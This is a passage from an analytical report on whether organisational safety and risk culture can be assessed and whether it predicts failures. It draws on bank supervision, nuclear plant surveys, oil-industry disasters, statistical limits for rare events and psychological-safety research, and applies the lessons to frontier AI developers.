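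This is a good answer to the charge that findings reflect one examiner's impressions. It is weaker evidence that the patterns lead to losses, because ten colleagues can all share a mistaken theory. One consultant told Conley and colleagues that supervisors have views on what an unhealthy culture looks like but avoid stating them because no law forbids a dominant chief executive. If so, they are judging banks against an unwritten standard, which is harder to contest than a published one.

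### The Australian inquiry and staff surveys

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, began to focus seriously on culture after a scandal at Commonwealth Bank. In August 2017 the country's financial crime agency accused the bank of more than 50,000 breaches of money-laundering law, mostly late reports of large cash deposits. APRA appointed an independent three-person panel to investigate the bank's governance, accountability and culture.

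The panel reported in 2018 that financial success had "dulled the senses" of the bank. Directors had not challenged executives enough about non-financial risks, responsibility was unclear, and staff were slow to report and fix problems. Senior managers' pay had suffered little when things went wrong. The panel judged that the bank's framework for managing operational risk "worked better on paper than in practice". It also described a friendly, collaborative workplace where people trusted their colleagues so much that they criticised each other too little.

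APRA made the bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital until it had carried out a plan to fix the problems. It then told other large institutions to assess themselves. Global Relay's *How bank supervisors can better address behavior and culture* contrasts this approach with the on-site Dutch examinations. Self-assessment is cheaper, but complacent boards may be the least able to assess themselves accurately.

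APRA later divided risk culture into ten dimensions. Five concern behaviour, such as leadership, challenge in decision-making, and whether staff pass on bad news, and five concern formal arrangements, such as risk limits, controls and incentives. In 2021 APRA began surveying staff, starting with a trial among general insurers. It asked employees of different institutions the same questions so that it could compare each institution with its peers.

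Elizabeth Sheedy and Barbara Griffin of Macquarie University in Sydney developed a questionnaire, the Macquarie University Risk Culture Scale, for research inside banks. They ask staff whether people genuinely value risk management, whether they deal with problems early, whether they ignore or excuse breaches, and whether their immediate manager sets a good example. Despite its name, the scale measures climate, and the researchers published it as a measure of "risk climate". In a study of banks in Australia and Canada, they found that senior staff tended to view this climate more favourably than the people below them did, so a supervisor who talks only to directors could get too positive an account.

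| Method | What assessors judge | Whose evidence they use |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch examination | How a board decides, leads and communicates, rated red, orange or green | Mainly directors and senior staff; sometimes employees more widely |
| Commonwealth Bank inquiry | Governance, accountability and culture, with recommendations but no score | Directors, executives, staff and the bank's records |
| APRA survey | Ten dimensions, compared with other institutions | Employees |
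| Macquarie scale | Four aspects of risk climate, compared between business units | Employees, from junior staff to senior managers |

### Effective challenge and the three lines of defence

Banks also employ staff to question risky decisions. The idea of effective challenge, which NIST later put in its Playbook, comes from this practice. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk that bankers usually call SR 11-7. Model risk is the danger of losing money through a faulty or misused model, such as one that predicts which borrowers will default.

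The agencies defined effective challenge as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. They said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on launching the model has little incentive to find faults, one who does not understand the mathematics cannot find them, and one whom the developers can ignore will not get them fixed. NIST's short description in the Playbook covers expertise and authority but not incentives, so a developer could follow it and still pay its reviewers for launching on time.

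The US agencies have since withdrawn the 2011 guidance, which set out the original meaning of effective challenge. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces a replacement, dated 17 April 2026, that applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They excluded generative AI and AI agents from it as too new and fast-changing, and planned to ask for information on how banks use them.

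The three lines of defence, which the Playbook also lists, are a way to organise such checks. In a bank, the first line is lending officers and others who take risks, the second is risk and compliance staff, and the third is internal auditors, who report to the board. For a new type of mortgage, the lending team would propose the terms, risk managers could reject the team's forecast of defaults, and auditors would later check whether anyone had taken the objection seriously.

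A bank can set up all three lines and still have little challenge to its risk-taking. Lending staff may stop worrying about risk because they think it is the second line's job, and risk managers often depend on lending staff for information. In *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), a British parliamentary commission found that the three lines had created a false sense of security. Risk, compliance and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in revenue, and much of the work had become box-ticking. Kroll and colleagues describe the same problem in other industries, where people carry out risk management for its own sake.

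### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, had risk staff, models and limits when it failed in March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The Federal Reserve's review, published the following month, found that the bank had repeatedly exceeded its internal limits in tests of higher interest rates. In April 2022 managers responded by changing the model to assume that depositors would leave their money in the bank for longer, which lowered the measured risk.

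A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much such an assumption matters. Suppose a bank has $100 in bonds, $90 in deposits and $10 of its own capital. Duration measures, in years, how sensitive something's value is to interest rates. If the bonds have a duration of 4, a rise of two percentage points cuts their value by about 4 × 2% × $100 = $8. Deposits that customers leave in the bank at low interest rates become more valuable to it when market rates rise, which offsets part of the loss. If the deposits have an assumed duration of 2, the offset is 2 × 2% × $90 = $3.60, and the estimated loss is $4.40, or 44% of the bank's capital. If managers assume 3.5 instead, the offset grows to $6.30 and the estimated loss falls to $1.70, or 17%, even though the bank still holds the same bonds.

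A change like this can be legitimate if depositors really are that loyal. But the Fed's review found the bank's case for it poorly supported, and in March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day. The bank had also gone without a chief risk officer for much of 2022. Its staff could calculate the danger, but evidently nobody had enough influence to make managers sell bonds or hedge the risk instead of changing the assumption. The bank had a risk department, a model and a set of limits, so a supervisor who checked only for those would have missed the problem.

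### Supervisors' powers and their retreat since 2025

Bank supervision differs from the NIST framework mainly because supervisors have powers over banks that NIST lacks over AI developers. A supervisor can demand minutes, interview directors and sit in on board meetings, then require changes or more capital.

Supervisors' powers are of little use unless they use them promptly. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, and the Fed's review concluded that supervisors had not pushed hard enough for fixes. American regulators have since moved towards narrower supervision. Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026) describes a broader effort to make supervision less subjective and refocus it on financial risk.

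In November 2025 the Fed told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks instead of "processes, procedures and documentation" that do not threaten a bank's soundness, as ABA Banking Journal's *Fed releases new principles for bank supervision* (2025) reports. Michael Barr, the Fed governor who had led the review of Silicon Valley Bank, warned against narrowing oversight. The Fed's updated principles of May 2026 set a higher standard for taking enforcement action over unsafe practices, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026). Examiners will now normally be more lenient about problems that a bank finds itself, which gives staff a reason to look for them. They will also ordinarily rely on the bank's internal auditors to confirm that a problem has been fixed, which works only if the auditors are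 independent enough to report when it has not.

US agencies also want to change the ratings that examiners give banks, known as CAMELS after their six components: capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Under a proposal from May 2026, the management rating would cover fewer issues and count for less in the overall rating, according to Debevoise's *What the FFIEC's Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026). Examiners would still look at governance, internal controls and audit, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026). But US supervisors are giving up much of their ability to penalise weak management before it endangers a bank's finances, which is a real loss if culture is useful mainly as an early warning.

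The European Central Bank (ECB) is retreating more cautiously. In July 2024 it published a draft guide on governance and risk culture after concluding that banks' progress had "not generally been sufficient", according to Covington's *ECB publishes draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024). ECB (2026) announced in June that a report containing only good practices would replace the draft, with publication planned for early 2027. FStech's *ECB to streamline governance requirements to ditch outdated advice* links the change to more than 1,000 comments on the ECB's guidance. Frank Elderson, who wrote the foreword to the Dutch handbook and is now vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, said the aim was "not to lower the bar". The ECB's published advice on culture will become more like NIST's Playbook, a collection of suggestions, but ECB supervisors will still be able to question a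 bank's directors about how they have used it.

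## Do culture scores predict accidents and losses?

Managers and supervisors want to use culture scores to spot trouble early. This works only if organisations with poor scores go on to have more accidents or larger losses than those with good scores, which researchers call predictive validity. They usually report it as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. An r of 0 means no linear relationship between scores and accidents, and a negative r means better scores go with fewer accidents. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in accidents that the scores can account for.

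### Injuries at work

Most of the evidence concerns ordinary workplace injuries, which are common enough to count. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled the results of earlier studies. Across 13 samples with 421 groups, groups with a better safety climate had fewer accidents and injuries (r = −0.39). Across 27 samples with 27,639 individuals, the correlation between a person's own view of the climate and accidents was only −0.14. Group climate accounts for about 15% of the variation in accidents, and individual views account for about 2%. Both correlations were strengthened to correct for imprecise measurement. The uncorrected group correlation is −0.34.

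Christian and colleagues think the link is stronger for groups than for individuals because a shared view influences conduct more than a private one. Luck may be another reason, since a careless worker can go years without an injury, but some of that luck averages out across a team.

*How is safety climate formed* (He, 2019) calls safety climate "a robust predictor of safety outcomes". In most of the pooled studies, though, researchers collected survey answers and accident data at about the same time, and often the injuries had happened before the survey. A warehouse worker who saw a forklift hit a colleague in January will probably give the company lower marks in a March survey.

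*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) tested the two directions separately. Injuries predicted a group's later climate score with r = −0.29, and climate scores predicted later injuries with r = −0.24. The difference is very small, and the samples were modest, with 251 groups in one analysis and 448 in the other. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke had found the stronger correlation when the survey came first, but it mixed individual and group results. Climate and injuries probably affect each other, so a climate score is partly a record of past injuries. A company that already keeps a good injury log may therefore learn less from the survey than it would expect from the correlation.

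If climate and injuries both follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.24 means that roughly 58% of groups with a below-average climate would go on to have more injuries than average, compared with 42% of groups with an above-average climate. That difference is useful to an insurer with thousands of clients, but much less useful for judging one company.

The correlation between scores and injuries also varied by setting. After allowing for sampling error, Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation could lie anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18. Scores predicted injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over longer periods. Employees' view of management's commitment to safety was one of the best predictors (−0.30). Many questionnaires also ask how dangerous the job is, which inflates the correlation because roofers, for example, will report more danger and suffer more injuries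 than clerks, however good their managers are.

Even where scores predict injuries, a rising score may not mean that workers are behaving more safely. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* describes a factory workforce that answered the same survey at the start of a safety programme and a year later. The correlation between changes in climate scores and changes in workers' behaviour was large (0.56) but not statistically significant, which suggests that the comparison covered few groups.

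### Nuclear plants

Injury studies provide little evidence about reactor accidents, which are too rare to correlate with culture scores. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) examined less serious, more frequent events. In summer 2010 the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) surveyed a random sample of staff at 63 American nuclear sites, 97% of the total, and received 2,876 usable responses. Employees rated 110 statements on a seven-point scale, and the researchers kept 60 of those statements. They compared each site's average score with its performance in the same year and the next.

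| Measure of performance | r, same year | r, next year |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety concerns reported to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings linked to culture | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Rate of events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
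| Power production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Accidents to workers | 0.01 | −0.25 |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level. The table shows eight of the eleven measures in the study.

Of the 22 correlations with the overall score, 13 were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. So the survey measured something real about how plants run. But only three measures were significantly related to the score in both years: shutdowns, chemistry, and findings about how well the plant identifies and fixes problems. Some of the other measures are not fully independent of culture, because an NRC inspector decides whether to attribute a fault to culture.

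Sites where staff saw more of a questioning attitude in the survey had fewer people taking safety concerns to the regulator, both that year (r = −0.41) and the next (r = −0.48). This is encouraging for Govern 4.1, which includes critical thinking. Statements about personal responsibility, such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", had little predictive value. Nearly everyone agreed with them (average 6.54 out of 7). An AI developer that asked its engineers whether they personally care about safety would probably get the same result.

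Two of the researchers worked for the NRC and the third for INPO, which owned the survey, yet their conclusions are cautious. They write that a single survey cannot show that culture caused the differences, and that nobody has established a score that separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one. In *Nuclear industry safety culture*, Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019) cite this study and the two meta-analyses as evidence that "as safety culture improves, so does safety performance", but none of the three followed organisations as their culture improved.

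### The Snorre A blowout

Snorre A is a floating oil and gas platform in the Norwegian North Sea. Norsk Hydro took it over in 2000 from Saga Petroleum, which had been liquidated, and Statoil (now Equinor) took over in 2003, according to the company history site Equinor Industriminne. The platform's workforce answered a safety culture survey that year, and the results looked good.

On 28 November 2004 the crew was pulling a length of steel casing out of a damaged well when the suction drew gas up from the reservoir. The gas escaped through a worn section of pipe and out of the seabed beneath the platform, where a spark could have ignited it. Helicopters evacuated most of the 216 people on board. The 35 who stayed mixed the remaining materials into heavy drilling mud and pumped it into the well. This stopped the flow the next day, and nobody died.

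Statoil's inquiry into the Snorre A gas blowout blamed "inadequate planning and appreciation of the risk" and a failure to follow the company's governing documents (Oil & Gas Journal, *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak*). Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority found failures at every stage of the work, among both onshore and offshore staff. Another company analysis, summarised in Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005), found that people had not sufficiently welcomed objections and critical questions. *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery* (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008) traced the accident to a culture of optimising business performance and credited the crew's imagination with the recovery.

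The sociologist Stian Antonsen compared the 2003 survey with two of the investigations in 2009, and again in a chapter of *Assessing safety culture*. The survey results and the investigators' findings differed so much that they could have been about two different platforms. Antonsen concluded that such surveys could do little to predict accidents.

There are other possible explanations. More than a year passed between the survey and the blowout, and the platform had a new operator. Some of the worst failures were in planning, and a survey of a platform's crew may miss the planners onshore. The investigators also knew about the blowout, which may have influenced their findings. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015) warns that blaming a poor culture can end the search for an accident's causes too early, and the National Academies note that people in the offshore industry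 often invoke safety culture to explain disasters after they happen. A fair test would be to send the same investigators to a platform that had not had an accident and see whether they found as much wrong.

Even so, the survey missed a reluctance to hear objections, which a culture survey should detect. Rolfsen (2017), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, reports that questionnaires and interviews gave different results at Norway's rail administration, and judges that questionnaires are not enough on their own. Maturity ladders may do worse. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, found that higher ladder scores went with worse safety outcomes. One possible reason is that people in open organisations report more of their mishaps, which makes those organisations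 look less safe.

### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The refinery's low rate of personal injuries had reassured BP. In 2004 it was far below the industry average.

That rate mostly measures slips, falls, cuts and burns. Gloves and handrails prevent many of these injuries, but keeping hydrocarbons inside a tower depends on maintenance, working alarms and sound design. Engineers call the first kind of protection personal safety and the second process safety. A refinery can improve one while neglecting the other. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of acceptable process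 safety. The nuclear study's results are consistent with this. In the first year, workers' accident rate and lost power production were the only measures with no significant link to the overall score or any of its parts. In the second year, the accident rate was the only measure with no significant link to the overall score.

Texas City also had a culture assessment that gave the right warning. In late 2004 the refinery's manager hired consultants, the Telos Group, who surveyed more than 1,000 workers and interviewed over 100. In January 2005 they reported an exceptional fear of a catastrophic accident among workers and heavy pressure to put production and cost first. The company did not act on the report in time, and the explosion came about two months later.

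The evidence from Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that Transocean owned and BP hired, is more mixed. Consultants from Lloyd's Register surveyed and interviewed the crew on the rig from 12 to 16 March 2010 and rated it relatively strong in many core aspects of safety management. On 20 April the well blew out, and 11 people died in the explosion and fire. But according to the presidential commission on the spill, 46% of the crew members surveyed had felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, and 15% had felt that there were not always enough people to do the work safely.

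The overall judgement was reassuring, and although the answer about reprisals might have alarmed a reader, nobody could have known from either that a blowout was five weeks away. Nobody can tell whether 46% was an unusual warning or a common complaint offshore without knowing how crews on the three other Transocean rigs the consultants examined in the same review answered that question, and what happened on those rigs afterwards.

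### Banks

Bank losses are more common than reactor meltdowns, so it should be easier to test whether culture scores predict bank losses than whether they predict meltdowns. But few researchers have compared the scores with later losses, and questionnaires such as the Macquarie scale are fairly new. Most of the evidence is about related things: employees' trust in managers, the standing of risk staff, and honesty in experiments.

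*The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) compared two measures of a company's values. The first was the values that large American companies advertised on their websites, where about 70% mentioned integrity or respect. These statements had no detectable relationship with performance. The second was a Great Place to Work Institute survey that asked employees whether managers were honest and ethical and whether their actions matched their words. Companies where employees answered yes tended to be more profitable and more valuable. However, the study looked at profit rather than accidents or large losses, and the companies had chosen to take part in the survey. Profitable firms may also find it easier to keep promises to their staff. Still, the study suggests that an outsider assessing an AI developer can learn little from its published principles and should ask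 its employees.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli used public filings to build a more structural measure, an index of the strength of the risk function at large American banks. It covered, for example, whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and smaller extreme losses during it. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) similarly found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board did better in the crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive.

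These studies have an advantage over surveys because they rely on pay and reporting lines, which are matters of record. But cautious directors may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, so giving a reckless bank the same organisation chart might achieve little. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and René Stulz (2012) found that banks that did badly in the 1998 financial crisis also tended to do badly ten years later. This could reflect their business models as much as their culture.

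Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal (2014) tried to observe culture directly. They asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, with up to $20 for each winning toss. Nobody could tell whether an individual had cheated, but honest reports should average about 50% wins. Employees first asked about their leisure reported 51.6% wins, while those first asked about their work at the bank reported 58.2%. The researchers concluded that the bank's business culture favoured dishonesty.

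Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and found no significant effect. The first result may have been a fluke or specific to that bank, so it cannot support a general claim about bankers. Neither team tested whether banks whose employees cheat at coin tosses later lose more money.

### The arithmetic of rare disasters

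The studies so far used outcomes that happen fairly often. A frontier AI developer, one that builds the most capable models, would want to know whether its culture score predicts a disaster, which is much harder to test because disasters are rare.

Imagine that organisations with a weak culture suffer a disaster in 1 year out of 100, and those with a strong culture in 1 out of 200. Culture therefore halves the risk, which is a large effect. Researchers usually plan a study so that it has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and only a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. The standard approximation for the number of observations in each group is:

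n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% requirements, and p₁ and p₂ are the two yearly risks. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.005, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0149 ÷ 0.000025, or roughly 4,700 organisation-years in each group.

There are perhaps a dozen frontier AI developers. If six had a weak culture and six a strong one, the study would take nearly 800 years. Over ten years, there would be a 40% chance of no disaster at all and about a 14% chance that disasters happened only at developers with a strong culture. Even if a weak culture made a disaster ten times as likely (1 in 20 rather than 1 in 200), the study would need about 200 organisation-years in each group, which would take 34 years. The calculation also assumes that cultures don't change and that the two groups are alike in every other way, which they would not be.

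A dozen organisations are too few to test whether culture scores predict even lesser events, like those Morrow and colleagues counted. With 12 data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, which is much stronger than the overall links between climate and injuries in the meta-analyses. Morrow and colleagues describe an earlier study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations that had the same problem. Its correlations had the expected sign but were not significant.

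Comparing teams within developers would supply many more data points, and the injury studies found their clearest results at group level. Such comparisons could show whether teams with poor scores have more security lapses or skip more tests. They would not show which company is safer, and someone would still have to argue that the lapses are related to disasters. At Texas City, BP wrongly assumed such a link between injuries and disasters.

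### Scores with money attached

In most research surveys, employees have little reason to lie, because nobody's pay depends on the answers. When a bonus or a public rating depends on them, the correlations found in those studies may no longer hold. A measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target, a problem economists call Goodhart's law.

Injury records may miss many injuries. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which suggested that workers fail to report up to two thirds of injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline or the loss of a reward. A factory that pays a bonus for a month without injuries may therefore get fewer reports without having fewer injuries.

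Something similar happened on Deepwater Horizon. Transocean required workers to record the hazards they noticed, but according to the *New York Times*, consultants who visited the rig in March 2010 learned that many had entered fake data, which distorted the company's picture of safety there. After the disaster, which killed 11 people, Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety, as measured by its incident rates, and paid executives a safety bonus on that basis. The calculation followed the company's formula, which gave too little weight to deaths.

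Culture surveys are even easier to influence than injury records, because a manager does not have to falsify anything. Suppose 60 people in a department of 100 would answer favourably. The score is 60% if everyone replies, but 75% if half of the 40 critics do not. A manager could discourage critics from replying by hinting that the survey is not really anonymous, or exclude some of them by holding it just after the most frustrated people have left.

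A manager can also raise an average score without improving its weakest part. Suppose a score averages four questions with results of 85%, 80%, 75% and 40%, and the 40% is for "I can report a problem without fear". The average is 70%. If the manager raises each of the first three results by eight points, perhaps through better training and friendlier meetings, the average rises to 76% and the manager earns the bonus, even though people are just as afraid to report problems as before.

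Culture scores are likely to be most misleading for the teams with the worst culture, because staff who fear their manager have the most reason to give the answers the manager wants. Since staff in an open team can complain freely, a frightened team under enough pressure could score higher than an honest one. A company that ranked its teams by score would then reward the wrong managers.

Keeping pay separate from survey scores avoids much of this, but it makes a poor score easier to ignore, as BP's managers did in early 2005. A company could instead reward managers for fixing the problems that a survey reveals, and have someone outside the department check the fixes. Managers would then have a reason to want candid answers, but also to prefer problems that are easy to fix.

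## Does psychological safety lead people to report problems?

Almost half of the Deepwater Horizon crew members who answered the March 2010 survey felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Researchers call the opposite condition psychological safety. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines it as a shared belief that a team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". These risks include admitting an error, asking for help and questioning a plan, each of which can make a person look incompetent or annoy someone who decides on promotions.

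Psychological safety overlaps with trust but is not the same. *Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) explains that trust means giving other people the benefit of the doubt, while psychological safety means expecting them to give it to you. An engineer may trust a colleague enough to use her code unchecked, yet not dare to tell her that it has a bug.

Psychological safety also differs from comfort. Members of a close-knit team may avoid disagreement to stay on good terms, as the managers of Commonwealth Bank did. Psychological safety does not mean low standards either, since Edmondson excludes "a careless sense of permissiveness". A surgical team can insist on counting every instrument after an operation and still thank the nurse who admits to a miscount.

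### A hospital study with an unexpected result

Edmondson came to the subject through a study of drug errors in the early 1990s. She expected hospital units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer errors, but *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) reported the opposite.

The study covered eight units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, medical investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports from staff. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, depending on the unit. Edmondson separately surveyed the staff. Units whose staff gave higher ratings to their nurse manager's coaching (r = 0.74) or to their unit's performance (r = 0.76) had more errors. The link became slightly stronger when she controlled for how ill patients were, so sicker patients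 did not explain it.

Her explanation was that the better-led units were more willing to report their errors. Two further findings supported this. Errors that the investigators knew about only from voluntary reports correlated strongly with coaching (0.79), while errors that they also found in the charts correlated much more weakly (0.31, not statistically significant). A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. With one exception, that ranking closely matched the error rates.

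Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) describes what the second researcher would have seen in the most punitive and most open units. In the more punitive units, managers tended to wear business suits, and one nurse who had made an error said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old". Managers in the more open units often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff. Edmondson told the magazine that this was "very much a local phenomenon" rather than an effect of organisational culture, since units in the same hospital differed so much. Zohar found similar differences in safety climate between work groups in one manufacturing company.

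Eight units make a very small sample, and only 55% of staff returned the survey. Answers to the question closest to the theory, about whether colleagues hold mistakes against a person, correlated less strongly with error rates (0.44), and the correlation was not statistically significant. Edmondson did not show that the open units were safer, though people who retell the story often say so. She wrote that her data could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected.

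### What a count of reports can show

The same difficulty affects any organisation that counts reported hazards, near-misses or security flaws. The number of reports depends on how many problems exist and what share of them people report. In this invented example, three companies differ in both.

| | Hazards | Share reported | Reports | Hazards nobody reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 40 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
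| Company B | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| Company C | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |

Company B has two and a half times as many hazards as Company A, and its managers are unaware of 90 of them, yet a regulator who saw only the reports would think B twice as safe. Companies A and C would look identical to that regulator, although C has far more hazards.

A second, independent search would separate these cases. Suppose that auditors inspect each company and find half of its hazards. At Company A they find 20, of which staff had already reported 10. At Company B they find 50, of which staff had reported 5. The overlap gives an estimate of the total:

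total hazards ≈ (reports × hazards the auditors found) ÷ hazards on both lists

For Company A this is 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40, and for Company B it is 10 × 50 ÷ 5 = 100. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method assumes that a hazard's chance of appearing on one list does not depend on whether it appears on the other. Staff and auditors both tend to notice the obvious hazards, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. If 8 of Company B's hazards appeared on both lists instead of 5, the estimate would fall to about 63.

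Hospitals can compare staff reports with patients' records. *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) combined daily requests for reports with a daily review of records in 11 hospital units. An AI developer could compare the flaws its engineers report with those that outside testers find in the same model. The share of the testers' findings that engineers had already reported would be more informative than either total.

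Researchers disagree about whether fewer error reports mean better safety. In 2007 Vogus and Sutcliffe tested a questionnaire about safety habits on 1,685 nurses in 125 hospital units, and took fewer reported medication errors as a sign of better safety. Edmondson would suspect that some units with few reports were hiding their errors.

*Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk Safety Talk*, in Infection Control Today, describes a study of 54 nursing teams in four Belgian hospitals that suggests both readings can be right. Hannes Leroy and colleagues measured how much priority each team gave to safety and how safe its members felt speaking up. Teams that gave safety a higher priority reported fewer errors to their head nurses, while teams with more psychological safety reported more. The link between priority and fewer errors was also stronger in teams with high psychological safety, which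 makes sense if reports track real errors closely only where people feel free to report them. So a company that achieves both careful work and open reporting may see no change in its report count.

### The seven-item scale and its evidence

In a 1999 study, Edmondson applied the idea outside hospitals. She surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an American office furniture maker, including sales, production and product development teams. Her seven-item scale of psychological safety includes "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you" and "It is safe to take a risk on this team".

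About 39% of the variation in answers about psychological safety was between teams, compared with 3% for questions about personal motivation. This supports treating psychological safety as shared by team members. Teams that scored higher did more of what Edmondson called learning behaviour, which includes asking for feedback, discussing errors and experimenting. The correlation was 0.80 when team members rated both, and 0.60 when managers outside the team rated the learning behaviour. The second figure is more convincing because a cheerful team may rate itself highly on everything. But the managers gave a general impression of each team, and nobody counted the problems its members reported.

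Frazier and colleagues later pooled 136 samples with more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. They found that psychological safety had correlations of 0.62 with learning behaviour, 0.52 with information sharing and 0.43 with task performance, according to *Psychological safety* by Capezio, Barends and colleagues (2024). For incident reporting, Capezio and colleagues list only one study, which found weaker correlations of 0.36 for incidents that employees were involved in and 0.22 for incidents they had only observed. Psychological safety accounted for about 13% of the variation in the first kind of reporting and 5% in the second. Reporting an incident one has only observed often means reporting a colleague, and a friendly team may not make that any easier.

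Most of this research consists of surveys at one point in time. Capezio and colleagues reviewed 89 studies and placed only eight in the top three of five quality grades. It is also unclear whether feeling safe leads people to report problems or the reverse, since a person who reports a fault and gets thanked for it will probably feel safer afterwards. *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* covers 217 studies, all of which relied on people's own answers rather than observed behaviour. The evidence suggests that people who feel safe say they speak up more, and they probably do, but researchers have rarely checked.

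### Attempts to raise psychological safety

Researchers have more often measured psychological safety than tried to increase it. O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020), in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, found 14 programmes in healthcare. They included programmes that aimed only at speaking up because so few targeted psychological safety.

The results were mixed. O'Donovan and McAuliffe count five studies that found improvements in questioning, challenging, reporting or speaking up, three with mixed results and one with no significant change, although they list one study as both improved and mixed. Only three of the 14 studies treated psychological safety itself as an outcome. Two of these reported an improvement, and in the third, one team became more open and another did not.

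How these programmes were measured matters as much as how many succeeded. In one, interns watched videos of senior doctors describing their own struggles to speak up as interns. Afterwards the interns had better attitudes to speaking up to seniors, but they did no better in a practical exercise. In another, anaesthesiologists attended a workshop and then took part in simulated operations that gave them opportunities to object. The workshop made no significant difference, and only a quarter of participants spoke up to a fellow anaesthesiologist. A company that judged either programme by a satisfaction form could easily have concluded that it worked.

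The ambiguity of report counts also affects evaluations of two other programmes. One team of researchers presented a rise in reported concerns about unprofessional behaviour as progress, while another did the same with a fall in serious events and near-misses. Both readings are plausible, but a programme's managers could choose whichever suits their results.

Some better evidence suggests that leaders can increase psychological safety. Capezio and colleagues cite a controlled study in which leaders gave teams the goal of mastering a task, which directs attention to learning rather than to how others will judge the result. Psychological safety rose by 0.78 standard deviations, a large effect. *Antecedents of Workplace Psychological Safety in Public Safety and Frontline Healthcare*, a 2025 review, reports that a structured form of debriefing improved psychological safety in healthcare simulations,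 but it also finds limited attention to tested interventions. Neither result shows that staff will report more problems a year later, without researchers present and under deadline pressure.

### Whether a team can have too much

Edmondson noted in 1999 that learning behaviour takes time and may reduce efficiency in highly routine work. Liat Eldor, Michal Hodor and Peter Cappelli found some support for this in *The Limits of Psychological Safety* (2023). Performance on standard tasks improved as psychological safety rose from low to moderate levels, but declined at very high levels. The decline was weaker where team members held one another accountable for results. The study measured how well people did routine work, not whether they reported hazards, so it is a poor reason for a developer of new technology to discourage frank discussion.

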